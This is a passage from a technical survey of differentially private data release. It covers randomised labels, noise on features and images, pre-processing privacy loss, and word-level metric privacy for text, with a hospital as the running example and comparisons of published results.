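(predicted probability of c) × exp((|o_c| − |o_c − 1|)/λ),

and dividing by the total gives probabilities. Suppose a patient has asthma, the other possible diagnoses are bronchitis and pneumonia, and ε = 2, so λ = 1. The true vector (1, 0, 0) might become (1.4, −0.3, 0.8). If the model starts with no opinion, the formula gives 55% for asthma and 37% for pneumonia. If the model later comes to predict pneumonia with probability 60% and each of the others with 20%, the same vector gives 32% for asthma and 64% for pneumonia. The model trains on these changing probabilities. Recalculating them is post-processing, so it costs no privacy. In this example the revision is a mistake, and a model that is confidently wrong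 can reinforce its own errors in this way.

On average, the revisions help a great deal when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, ALIBI reached 55.0% at ε = 3, compared with 28.7% for two-stage training, but at ε = 8 the two were almost equal, at 74.4% and 74.1%. The comparison slightly favours ALIBI, because Malek and colleagues' network reached about 79% without privacy and Ghazi and colleagues' reached 76.4%, but that difference is too small to explain the 26-point gain at ε = 3. With ten classes the advantage is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, ALIBI reached 71.0% at ε = 1, compared with 63.7% for two-stage training, but its 84.2% at ε = 2.1 was below the 86.1% that two-stage training reached at ε = 2.

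The noisy vector adds partial evidence about every class, which becomes useful once a model can rule most of them out, but it does not make a single label easier to guess. With 100 equally likely classes and ε = 3, the optimality proof for RRWithPrior implies that nobody can guess a label correctly more than 17% of the time from any ε-DP release. A hospital that released noisy vectors would let each recipient choose how to denoise them, but recipients would need training software that accepts probabilities as labels.

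### Borrowing labels from similar records

*Label differential privacy via clustering* (Esfandiari, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2021) replaces some labels with ones drawn from similar records. The data holder groups the records by their features, calculates the share of each label in each group and adds a little Laplace noise to the shares. The data holder then raises very small shares to a minimum τ and rescales the rest. Each record keeps its label with probability 1 − λ and otherwise gets a label drawn at random according to its group's noisy shares. Without the minimum, a label with a share of zero could appear in the release only if it was true.

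A label with share τ is 1 + (1 − λ)/(λτ) times as likely to appear on a record that truly has it as on one that doesn't. Suppose the hospital has ε = 1, uses half of it for the noisy shares and sets τ at 10%. The remaining half limits this ratio to e^0.5, so the hospital has to redraw 94% of the labels. In a group of 500 similar patients, 50 of whom have diabetes, the file would still show about 50 diabetic labels, but only about eight would belong to diabetic patients. Plain flipping at ε = 1 would produce about 158 diabetic labels, 37 of them true.

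The clustered file therefore gives the right risk for the group without any correction. But a learner can infer less from it about who within the group is at risk, because diabetic patients are only 1.6 times as likely as the others to be labelled diabetic, compared with 2.7 times under plain flipping.

Redrawing labels within groups works well if everyone in a group has a similar risk, even if their labels differ. A group in which every patient has a 10% risk is ideal, unlike one that mixes patients at 0% and 20%. Esfandiari and colleagues measure the average gap between a record's label probabilities and its group's, which they call heterogeneity, φ. With two classes and no further correction, they prove a bound on the model's excess error that levels off at around φ/(1 + (e^ε − 1)φ), however many records there are. A corrected loss function can remove this lasting error, but the model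 then needs more data. The groups must also have at least about 1/(εφ) records each. In their experiments on real data, redrawing within groups gave better accuracy than plain flipping for the same privacy.

Ghazi and colleagues used clustering to obtain priors for RRWithPrior. They grouped images using features that a network had learned without labels, then used noisy counts of the labels in each group as the priors. This improved accuracy considerably at ε of 0.1 and below. At ε = 8 it did worse than using no prior, because a group's label counts are only a rough guide to each image and the randomised labels were already reliable at that ε.

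### Learning the features without labels

Malek and colleagues also tested a method that uses very few labels. They divided the CIFAR-10 training images among 200 "teacher" models, giving each one 250 labelled images. Each teacher also learned from all 50,000 images without their labels. The teachers then voted, with added noise, on the labels of 500 images. A "student" model trained on those 500 labels and the unlabelled images reached 93.7% accuracy at ε = 1.6, with δ = 0.00001. With 800 teachers and 250 voted labels, the student reached 86.9% at ε = 0.29, higher than plain flipping achieved at ε = 2.

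This approach, an adaptation of a framework called PATE, did badly on CIFAR-100. The student reached 50.0% accuracy at ε = 16 and needed ε = 715 to reach 69.9%, which is too large to give meaningful privacy. With 100 classes, each teacher has only a few examples of each class, so the teachers disagree more and each vote reveals more about individual labels. The method also took at least 1,000 times as much computation as ALIBI, and it produces a trained model instead of a full set of randomised labels.

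Features learned from other data also improve accuracy. When Ghazi and colleagues treated CIFAR-100 as public data and pre-trained their network on it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with plain flipping at ε = 1 rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, twice the gain from adding a second stage.

### When ε is very small

At ε = 0.1 with ten classes, randomised response leaves 11% of labels unchanged, compared with 10% by chance. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) averages the gradients for a batch of examples and adds noise to the average, as DP-SGD does, instead of randomising individual labels. Each gradient describes how one example would shift the model's weights.

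It then uses the public features to remove some of that noise. For each image in a second random batch, it calculates the gradient for every possible label, which requires no private labels. The true average should lie close to some mixture of these gradients, so the method replaces the noisy average with the nearest mixture. This removes noise in directions that no set of labels could have produced.

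On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, this raised accuracy from 85.6% to 91.1% at ε = 0.1 and from 92.8% to 94.3% at ε = 1. Much of the gain came from an extra step that blends the mixture with equal weights for every label and image, to stop a few from dominating. Without that step, accuracy was 86.2% at ε = 0.1 and 91.3% at ε = 1, the latter worse than plain DP-SGD.

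A hospital cannot use LabelDP-Pro to share data, because the method produces no randomised labels and, like DP-SGD, protects only the trained model.

### Rare classes

RRWithPrior can leave out rare classes if it uses one prior for the whole dataset. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which four classes had 1,000 or 1,500 training images each and the other six had 4,500 to 5,000. At ε = 2, the formula for w_k gives k = 6, which excludes all four small classes. Average accuracy on those four was about 6%, compared with 70% for plain randomised response.

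BlockRR tilts the noise towards common labels but still allows every label to appear. It treats a label as a minority label if its share is less than e^(−1/σ) times the largest share, where σ is a setting the user chooses. If a record has a minority label, BlockRR releases each of the l most common labels with probability 1/K, which is higher than the 1/(e^ε + K − 1) under plain randomised response.

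BlockRR is identical to plain randomised response if no label counts as a minority label or if l = 0. Liu and Ding chose σ and l separately for each ε, and their best settings always met one of these conditions when ε was 3 or higher, so BlockRR gave no improvement over plain randomised response at those privacy levels.

At lower ε, BlockRR shows little clear benefit over plain randomised response. At ε = 1, BlockRR reached 55.1% accuracy and plain randomised response 53.7%, a gap smaller than the run-to-run variation of more than two points. Both exceeded 92% without privacy. When Liu and Ding averaged accuracy over the ten classes, so that rare ones counted equally, plain randomised response did better at every ε from 0.6 to 3. On a second dataset with even rarer classes, BlockRR was 2.4 points ahead at ε = 1. But its score was the best of seven settings of l, whose test accuracies ranged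 from 55.6% to 58.3%, so some of that lead probably comes from selecting the highest score. BlockRR clearly improves on RRWithPrior with a single prior, but a hospital that cares about rare diagnoses would do at least as well with plain randomised response.

### Numerical labels

For numerical labels, randomised response on bins uses a prior to choose the bins. *RPWithPrior* (2026) uses one to choose a continuous interval from A₁ to A₂. If the true label is inside the interval, the method favours values within a distance ζ of it, which are e^ε times as likely as equally wide ranges elsewhere. The chance of landing within ζ of the truth is

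2ζ/(2ζ + e^(−ε)(A₂ − A₁)),

and the method picks the interval that maximises this chance multiplied by the share of labels inside. Labels outside the interval get a random value from within it, or the hospital can first move them to its nearer end.

Suppose hospital stays range from 0 to 30 days, 90% of them last under 10 days, ε = 1 and ζ is one day. If the interval covers the whole range, 15% of released values fall within a day of the truth. If it covers only 0 to 10 days, 32% do, even though the method can no longer release accurate values for the longest stays. If the hospital has no outside source for the prior, it has to estimate it from its own noisy labels, which uses up part of ε.

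The paper compares six methods on three datasets by mean squared error. On 1,994 records of crime in US communities, RPWithPrior had the lowest error at ε = 1 (0.041), followed by Laplace noise (0.053) and bins (0.096). Without privacy, the error was about 0.018. On 1.6 million advertising records from the company Criteo, a method whose noise averages to zero had an error of 4,631, compared with 5,743 for RPWithPrior and about 3,000 without privacy. This fits the argument that such unbiased noise is better for very large datasets. But at ε = 0.1 and below, RPWithPrior had the lowest error on Criteo too.

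In the paper's results on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts, staircase noise, a variant of Laplace noise, had a lower average error than RPWithPrior for ε from 0.8 to 2. The paper nevertheless describes RPWithPrior, its own method, as the best at every ε. At ε = 1, the errors were 0.89 for staircase noise and 1.07 for RPWithPrior, compared with about 0.59 without privacy. At ε = 0.5 and below, every method had an error of more than 1.4, which is worse than the error of about 1.33 from predicting the average price for every district.

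### A genetic study

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for association with a trait, such as high cholesterol. Earlier private methods added noise to the results. Each result needed more noise as more were published, so these methods released only the strongest few. *GOPHER* (Nandi, Neel and Cho, 2025) randomises each participant's trait once and computes every result from the randomised traits. Because post-processing does not weaken differential privacy, a researcher can then publish results for any number of variants without further privacy loss. The guarantee treats participants' genomes as public.

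The simplest version of GOPHER sorts trait values into 80 bins and finds the ε-DP randomiser with the smallest expected squared error, using the same prior for everyone. The next version gives each person their own prior by training a genetic predictor on the randomised traits of some participants and predicting the traits of the rest. The most elaborate version directly minimises the error in the final statistics and accounts for relatives in the study.

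Nandi and colleagues tested these methods on 100,000 UK Biobank participants and 500,000 variants, and measured the correlation between the private statistics and the true ones (1 is a perfect match). For HDL cholesterol at ε = 1, the correlation was 0.02 for plain randomised response on the bins, 0.38 for the simplest version of GOPHER, 0.43 for the version with personal priors and 0.91 for the most elaborate version. The 0.91 needs some caution, because the same version got only 0.87 at ε = 3, even though it added less noise. At ε = 3, they recovered 94 or 95 of the 100 strongest associations with the two more advanced versions, and fewer than ten with methods that add noise to the results.

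Personal priors helped far more with simulated traits. When genes explained 20% of the variation in a simulated trait, personal priors raised the correlation at ε = 1 from 0.40 to 0.72. Genes explain a similar share of the variation in HDL cholesterol, about 23%, but the gain was only 0.05. The simulated traits followed a simple additive model similar to the predictor's, but real traits may not.

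### Why image benchmarks flatter these methods

The table compares the main results with a simpler method at the same ε. Results from before 2025 are marked as history.

| Method | Data | ε | Result | Simpler method | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training (2021, history) | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 63.7% | 60.0%, plain flipping | 95.0% |
| Two-stage training (2021, history) | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 92.2% | 89.9%, plain flipping | 95.0% |
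| ALIBI (2021, history) | CIFAR-100 | 3 | 55.0% | 28.7%, two-stage training | about 79% |
| LabelDP-Pro (2024, history) | MNIST | 0.1 | 91.1% | 85.6%, DP-SGD | over 99% |
| GOPHER (2025) | HDL cholesterol | 1 | correlation 0.91 | 0.02, plain flipping of bins | 1 |
| BlockRR (2026) | CIFAR-10, unequal classes | 1 | 55.1% | 53.7%, plain flipping | 92.9% |
| RPWithPrior (2026) | California house prices | 1 | squared error 1.07 | 1.01, Laplace noise | 0.59 |

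The main improvements since 2021 are for genetic studies and for very small ε, where LabelDP-Pro helps people who need only a trained model. For releasing class labels at moderate ε, BlockRR does not clearly improve on plain flipping, and it was not tested against ALIBI.

Malek and colleagues warn that image benchmarks are an unusual case. Anyone looking at a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck can see what it is, so the label is hardly a secret. Such labels are also easy to recover, because a network with good features can sort the images into near-perfect groups and needs only a few labels to name the groups. Malek and colleagues use these datasets because they are standard, but intend their methods for cases where the features leave the outcome uncertain, such as whether someone will buy a product after seeing an advertisement.

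The hospital's diabetes labels are an example. Even a very good model would put most patients' risk well below 27%. At ε = 1, RRWithPrior would label all of those patients "not diabetic" regardless of their recorded diagnosis. Only the minority with a predicted risk between 27% and 73% would get a label that depended on that diagnosis.

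## How much noise do the features need?

Flipping labels leaves the features in each row visible. The hospital has to randomise them too if it wants to protect birth dates, postcodes and test results. It releases every row separately, so the noise in each row has to hide the whole difference between one patient and another.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) matches the noise to the sensitivity of the published quantity. Sensitivity is the largest change that one record can make to that quantity. An average over many patients has low sensitivity. If a hospital publishes a patient's record itself, the sensitivity is the largest distance between any two possible records.

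### The Laplace rule

A patient's features are a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d). The ℓ1 distance between two records x and x′ is the sum of the differences |x_i − x′_i| over all d features. The ℓ1 diameter of the feature space, Δ₁, is the largest such distance between any two possible records.

The hospital adds independent Laplace noise of scale b to each feature and releases the noisy row z. As with numerical labels, replacing x_i with x′_i changes the density of the released value by a factor of at most exp(|x_i − x′_i|/b). The noise is independent across features, so these factors multiply to at most exp(Δ₁/b) for the whole row. Setting

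b = Δ₁/ε

therefore gives ε-DP.

Suppose the hospital has 20 features and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. Two records can differ by 1 in every feature, so Δ₁ = 20. Each feature gets only a twentieth of the privacy budget, and at ε = 1 the noise added to each has an average size of 20. If age originally ran from 0 to 100 years, a released age is wrong by 2,000 years on average.

### A small photograph

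A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a black image and a white one differ by 1 in every value, so Δ₁ = 3,072. At ε = 8, which is already a weak guarantee, the noise scale is 3,072/8 = 384, or 384 times the full range of a value.

The same rule can be used to calculate ε from a given amount of noise. Noise with an average size of 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, makes a photograph grainy but leaves it easy to recognise. The corresponding ε is 3,072 ÷ (16/255), or about 49,000. At that level e^ε has more than 21,000 digits, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

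Gaussian noise does better at moderate ε if the hospital accepts a small δ. The relevant distance is then the ordinary straight-line or ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Its maximum, Δ₂, is √3,072 for the photograph, or about 55. The textbook rule for the standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε,

but its proof covers only ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give an exact condition for any ε. Gaussian noise satisfies (ε,δ)-DP if and only if

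Φ(Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) − e^ε Φ(−Δ₂/2σ − εσ/Δ₂) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A computer can solve this for σ. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, the photograph needs σ of about 33, compared with a standard deviation of 543 for the Laplace noise. The textbook formula happens to give enough noise at ε = 8, but at ε = 9 it gives too little.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 33 times the pixel range is still far too much. Even the average of all 3,072 noisy values, which measures the photograph's overall brightness, has a standard error of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At very large ε the advantage reverses, because σ must be at least Δ₂/√(2ε), as Balle and Wang prove, and this bound falls more slowly than 1/ε. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16/255 corresponds to an ε of about 394,000.

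Recipients may denoise the file, since that is post-processing. Balle and Wang note that if the true values follow a normal distribution with variance w², the best estimate multiplies each noisy value's distance from the mean by w²/(w² + σ²). With σ = 33 and a typical pixel variance, that factor is below 0.0001. The denoised photograph therefore has a much smaller squared error than the noisy one, but it is a nearly uniform grey that shows hardly any of the original picture.

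### Counting ε per pixel

Some researchers keep noisy images useful by defining ε for smaller units than a whole image. *LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He, 2026) removes the coarse brightness pattern from a face photograph, writes each colour pixel as 24 bits and applies randomised response to every bit, flipping the most important bits less often. Face-matching accuracy on a standard benchmark was 99.75% at ε = 20, compared with 99.77% without privacy protection. It fell to 89.3% at ε = 5.2 and to 52.9%, close to guessing, at ε = 1.

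These values of ε are per pixel. The images have 112 × 112 pixels, so ε = 20 per pixel adds up to about 251,000 for the whole photograph. Cao and colleagues concede that the bound for a full image is loose, but argue that independent noise in every pixel breaks up the contours that identify a face. In their test on the same benchmark, an attacker who tried to link a noisy photograph to a public one did only 4.5 percentage points better than chance.

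That attack was probably weak. The randomiser is public, so an attacker could apply it to the public photograph and use the face-matching network to compare the two noisy images. That network can match noisy faces almost perfectly, so the faces still contain identifying information.

### Why an average is so much cheaper

Suppose the data holder wants to publish only the average of 50,000 photographs. Replacing one photograph changes each value of the average by at most 1/50,000, so Δ₁ falls from 3,072 to 0.06. At ε = 8 the noise has an average size of 0.008, or about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too small to notice.

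If the data holder instead adds noise to every photograph and then averages them, the standard deviation of the noise falls only from 543 to 2.4. As with average ages in the local model, this is √n times (here 224 times) the noise needed when averaging first. Averaging first divides each person's contribution by n, while averaging afterwards divides the noise by only √n. For the same reason, some methods mix a few images before adding noise.

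The next table applies the Laplace rule to different releases. In the rows with 64, 10 and 1 numbers, each number lies between 0 and 1.

| Release | Δ₁ | Average noise at ε = 8 | ε at which the noise averages 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 3,072 | 384 | 49,000 |
| 64 numbers describing it | 64 | 8 | 1,020 |
| Ten numbers describing it | 10 | 1.25 | 159 |
| Its overall brightness | 1 | 0.125 | 16 |
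| The average of 50,000 photographs | 0.06 | 0.008 | 1 |

### Noisy features bias a model

With enough records, zero-mean noise on numerical labels averages out, but noise on features does not. If a model fits a straight line to one noisy feature, the noise multiplies the slope by v/(v + σ²), where v is the variance of the true feature and σ² is the variance of the noise. If ages have a standard deviation of 20 years and the hospital adds Laplace noise calibrated to a range of 100 years at ε = 1, the fitted effect of age is about 2% of the true effect, however many patients there are.

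*Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Dufraiche, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) works out this bias for Gaussian noise on the features combined with flipped yes/no labels. The budgets for the features and the label add up to the total ε. For a linear model with squared error, feature noise has the same average effect as a penalty of σ²/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pushes the coefficients towards zero. The hospital can publish σ, so a learner can subtract this penalty. The learner can also correct for the flipped labels with the inverse matrix.

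The tests used two US census tasks with about 670,000 and 880,000 rows, at ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. A model trained directly on the noisy rows converged on the wrong answer, and more data did not fix it. The corrected model came close to one trained on the true rows, and the remaining gap came from random variation between runs. But each row had only four features. The correction removes the bias but increases the variance, so it would not make the noisy photographs usable.

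### Clipping and projecting

Clipping is the simplest way to reduce Δ₁. The hospital chooses a limit ρ and shrinks any record whose absolute values sum to more than ρ. No two records are then more than 2ρ apart, so the noise scale is 2ρ/ε. Clipping works well if a few extreme records cause most of the diameter and matter little to the result.

With thousands of features, clipping doesn't help enough. A record at the clipping limit ρ has an average feature size of ρ/d, so the noise is 2d/ε times as large as the average feature. This ratio doesn't depend on ρ, because tighter clipping shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor. For the photograph at ε = 8, the ratio is 768.

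Reducing d lowers the ratio. One method that *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026) describes is to release only a random sample of m features from each record, each at ε/m. With m = 1 and ε = 8, the noise on the photograph's single released value has an average size of only 0.125. This works well for estimating the average of every feature across many people, but one pixel per photograph is not enough to recognise what is in it.

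Projection combines the features into a few new ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions in which records vary most. *Privacy-Preserving Clustering Algorithm and Parameter Selection for Collaborative Population Stratification* (2026) compares projecting genetic data before and after adding noise. Both orders are private if the directions are fixed in advance, but if projection comes first, the budget has to cover only the few features that remain. The approach assumes that the discarded directions don't matter. The directions can also reveal information, because in this system the participating institutions compute them from their own data. The ε of the noisy features does not cover the directions, so they need separate protection.

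### Learning the features from public data

A network trained on public images can turn a private photograph into a short list of useful numbers. In *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) used the CIFAR-10 training images as public data and the test images, artificially brightened, as private data. Their network converted each image into 64 numbers, and they added noise to these numbers before a second public network classified the image.

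At ε = 7.5, accuracy was 11.8% with Laplace noise, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and 29.3% with PrivUnit2, which releases a random direction biased towards the true one. Without noise, accuracy was 83.7%.

Ha and colleagues then reshaped the noise. They measured how strongly small changes in each direction affect the public classifier, stretched the data along the directions with the most effect, clipped the result, added the noise and undid the stretching. Undoing the stretching shrinks the noise in those directions and leaves more noise in directions that have little effect on the classifier. Accuracy with PrivUnit2 rose to 49.8%. The reshaping does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because everything except the noisy vector comes from public information.

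The gain depends on choosing the right directions. With PCA directions and the same stretching factors, accuracy at ε = 10 fell from 58% to 10%, below the 36% reached without reshaping. A release shaped for one classifier may therefore work badly for other purposes. At ε = 1, even the best version reached only about 14%. The experiment also used the noisy vectors only as inputs to networks already trained on clean public images, which is probably easier than training on the noisy vectors.

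### Protecting only some features

The hospital could also decide that some features need no protection. If it adds noise to two of its 20 features and releases the rest unchanged, Δ₁ falls from 20 to 2.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines this guarantee in general terms. A function Ψ extracts the public part of a record, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record and Ψ gives the same result for both versions of that record. For a photograph of a car, Ψ might return everything except the licence plate, and the guarantee then limits what anyone can infer about the plate. Label differential privacy is the special case in which only the label is private.

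They applied the idea to training, using a modified form of DP-SGD, rather than to releasing noisy records. On photographs of animal faces at ε = 8, treating a blurred copy of each image as public improved the FID of generated images from 286.7 to 101.9. FID measures how much generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better. For noisy releases, the reduction in noise may not be enough, because even a patch of 8 × 4 pixels has 96 colour values and needs Laplace noise with a scale of 12 times the pixel range at ε = 8.

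Public features can still identify someone. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that anyone who sees a photograph of the Batmobile knows whose car it is without reading the plate. Their guarantee therefore does not limit how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training set. If software is used to detect the plates, any plate it misses stays in the public part.

### Releasing tables without visible noise

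*Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) reports much better results for tables. A data holder trains a small network to turn each row into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The training penalises both poor predictions and a measure of privacy loss. The data holder then sends the embeddings to a server, which can train any kind of model on them. The paper compares this method with DP-Adam, a variant of DP-SGD.

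| Data | ε | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost | DP-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover, 7 classes | 0.5 | 65.1% | 69.6% | 81.9% | 65.1% |
| Forest cover, 7 classes | 1 | 66.8% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 65.4% |
| Higgs boson, 2 classes | 0.5 | 70.7% | 62.5% | 56.6% | 69.6% |
| Higgs boson, 2 classes | 1.5 | 82.3% | 81.5% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Adult income, 2 classes | 1 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% | 76.1% |
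| Adult income, 2 classes | 3 | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

The method also used less computation, measured as memory multiplied by training steps. It needed 695 units to reach 65% on the forest data at ε = 0.5, while DP-Adam needed 7,525. An attack that tried to reconstruct a categorical feature succeeded on 0.36% of rows with this method, compared with 4.5% for embeddings from a network trained with DP-Adam. But the attack succeeded on only 3.6% of rows with no privacy method, so it was not a demanding test.

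The ε in this table differs from the ε of the standard definition. The network gives each distinct row its own fixed embedding and nobody adds noise, so two neighbouring datasets always produce different outputs, which violates ε-DP for every finite ε. Vepakomma and Ponkshe obtain their ε from the estimated distribution of rows in the population. It describes how smoothly the density of embeddings varies from one row to the next, whereas differential privacy depends only on the randomiser's own randomness. They do not treat the network as secret, and anyone who has it could in principle invert it. The labels have no protection either. The results show that embeddings can be useful to many kinds of model, but they are not evidence that a differentially private table can be this accurate.

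### Limits and scales must not come from the private data

All the rules above assume that the hospital fixed the range of each feature, the clipping limit and any projection before looking at the records. Suppose it instead sets the range for length of stay from zero to the longest stay in its data, and one patient stayed 300 days while nobody else stayed more than 30. That patient's record makes the noise in all 10,000 rows ten times as large, and anyone who opens the file can see the difference.

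The proof fails because changing one record now changes how the hospital processes every other record. By group privacy, the guarantee could weaken from ε to nε. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Differentially Private PCA* (2025) addresses the same problem in data normalisation by including that step in its privacy analysis.

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) show in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* that the privacy loss is often much smaller than nε. They consider how many records a pre-processing step alters when one input record changes, and how far each one moves. If PCA is computed from the private data, changing one record may move all n, but each by an amount proportional to 1/n, so the total movement stays roughly constant as n grows.

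For a private algorithm that uses Laplace noise, filling p missing values among n records with the average multiplies ε by at most 1 + 2p/(n − p). With 500 missing values among 10,000 patients, ε increases by at most about 11%. PCA multiplies ε by at most 1 + 12.2/g, where g is the smallest relevant gap between the variances along successive directions. Rescaling every feature to a standard deviation of 1 multiplies ε by at most 1 + 4/s³, where s is the smallest original standard deviation.

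The constants are large, although Hu and colleagues call the typical increase minimal. They assume that every record has length at most 1, so g cannot exceed 1 and the factor for PCA is at least 13. With 20 features, s is at most 0.22, which makes the factor for rescaling more than 350. These are upper bounds, and far better than a factor of 10,000, but a hospital that started at ε = 1 could no longer promise much privacy. The bounds also assume that the hospital keeps the scales and directions secret, since publishing them would be a further release.

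For some datasets the bounds are too weak to be useful. If g is close to 1/n, the PCA factor grows in proportion to n. Deduplication can be just as bad when records are slightly too far apart to count as duplicates of one another but all lie close to one central point. Adding a record at that point makes the software delete all the others. Hu and colleagues cite an attack by Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) that exploits this effect and increased the measured ε of DP-SGD more than fivefold.

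The remedy is to test the data first. For PCA, the data holder picks a minimum value for the gap g, counts how many records would have to change before g fell below it, and adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is too low, about 12 or less at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the procedure returns no answer. The guarantee then holds for every dataset, with a slightly larger ε. A hospital can avoid most of this by using public limits, such as 0 to 120 years for age, and a projection learned from someone else's data.

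## Can text be sanitised word by word?

Hospitals record much of their patient information as free text, such as discharge letters. Free text is harder to randomise than a number or a label because it has no fixed range and no short list of possible values.

Suppose the hospital randomises each letter separately, as it did with rows of features. The ε-DP bound then has to hold for every pair of possible letters. At ε = 1, a letter about a broken wrist and one about lung cancer would have to produce similar distributions of outputs. Thousands of outputs might still be enough to estimate a few statistics, but a reader could learn little from any one of them.

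Randomising single words has the same problem. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, covers 400,000 words. If the hospital applied the K-class rule to that vocabulary at ε = 1, about one word in 147,000 would stay unchanged. To keep half the words, it would need ε = 12.9 per word, and the replacements for the other half would be unrelated to the originals.

### Letting the guarantee weaken with distance

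Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, avoid this by using a weaker definition, metric differential privacy, which researchers first developed for location data. For any two inputs x and x′ at distance d(x, x′), and any output y, it requires

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y].

A phone that satisfies this definition can report roughly where its owner is without revealing the exact house, because the report distinguishes distant cities but makes nearby houses hard to tell apart. If the distance between any two different inputs is 1, the definition is the same as ordinary ε-DP in the local model.

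For words, the distance comes from an embedding, which assigns each word a list of numbers so that words with similar uses are close together. Suppose "asthma" is 2 units from "bronchitis" and 10 from "trombone". At ε = 0.5, any given output can be at most 2.7 times as likely when the original word is "asthma" as when it is "bronchitis". For "asthma" and "trombone", the limit is 148 times. The output can therefore reveal that the original word is about lung disease while leaving some doubt about which one.

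The algorithm looks up the word's embedding φ(w), adds a random vector z, and outputs the vocabulary word nearest to the result. The density of z is proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of z. To draw z, the algorithm picks a random direction and then a length from a Gamma distribution with mean n/ε, where n is the number of dimensions.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. For any point in the embedding space, the distances to φ(w) and φ(w′) differ by at most d(w, w′), the distance between the two words. Swapping w for w′ therefore changes the density at that point by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(w, w′)). Finding the nearest word is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

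### One sentence at two noise levels

In *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024), Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues ran this algorithm on a film review whose writer fell asleep ten minutes before the film ended. They first removed punctuation and common words, which left 20 words. The table shows the results for eight of them, using a 50-dimensional embedding.

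| Original | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| asleep | awake | uranium |
| minute | minute | sergei |
| end | closing | inextricably |
| really | really | cleric |
| really | good | genus |
| bored | bored | belleau |
| not | unable | bigalow |
| caring | caring | deck |

At ε = 10, the noise has an average length of 5, and 11 of the 20 words were unchanged. At ε = 1, the average length is 50, and all 20 words changed. A classifier trained on reviews sanitised at ε = 10 correctly labelled 77.4% of reviews as positive or negative, matching the accuracy of one trained on the originals. Accuracy fell to 52.1% with training reviews sanitised at ε = 1, barely better than guessing.

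### Why this ε cannot be compared with an ordinary one

In metric differential privacy, ε is a rate per unit of distance, so its value depends on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every number in the embedding by ten would produce the same noisy words with a tenth of the ε. Feyisetan and colleagues say that their ε is "in general incomparable" with that of standard differential privacy.

Values of ε are hard to compare even between embeddings or algorithms. On news articles at ε = 10, the algorithm above changed 23% of words with 50 dimensions and 69% with 300, because the noise vector gets longer with more dimensions. On film reviews at ε = 5 and 300 dimensions, it changed 97% of words, while another algorithm, TEM, changed 1.4% and left the sleepy review unchanged.

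Feyisetan and colleagues suggest choosing ε by measuring how the algorithm changes words. They ran each word through it 1,000 times. At ε = 5 with 50 dimensions, no word came back unchanged more than 500 times, and every word had at least 300 different replacements. These counts are more informative than ε alone, but they don't account for what the rest of the sentence could reveal to an attacker.

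### Length, grammar and style

*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum, 2022) raises several objections to sanitising text word by word. Replacing each word separately preserves the text's length, so a 150-word letter can never produce the same output as a 200-word letter. Under ordinary differential privacy, this alone rules out any finite ε, so the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. The algorithm also has no embedding for a word outside its vocabulary. Leaving the word in exposes it, and deleting it changes the length.

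The privacy guarantee also weakens as the text gets longer. If each word has an ordinary guarantee of ε, then n words have a guarantee of nε, by composition. Metric privacy has the same problem, but it is less visible because the distance, which is summed over all the words, grows instead of ε. If a letter names a diagnosis five times, the attacker gets five independent noisy copies of it, while the hospital still reports the same ε.

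The algorithm introduces grammatical errors because it replaces each word without regard to its neighbours. In a test on 1,000 words, 17.3% changed part of speech at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. Word order and much of the writer's style stay the same. Mattern and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell which of ten people had written a sanitised film review. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. The sentiment scores, which measure how useful the text still is, come from a classifier trained on sanitised reviews.

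| ε | Author, attacker trained on originals | Author, attacker trained on sanitised text | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

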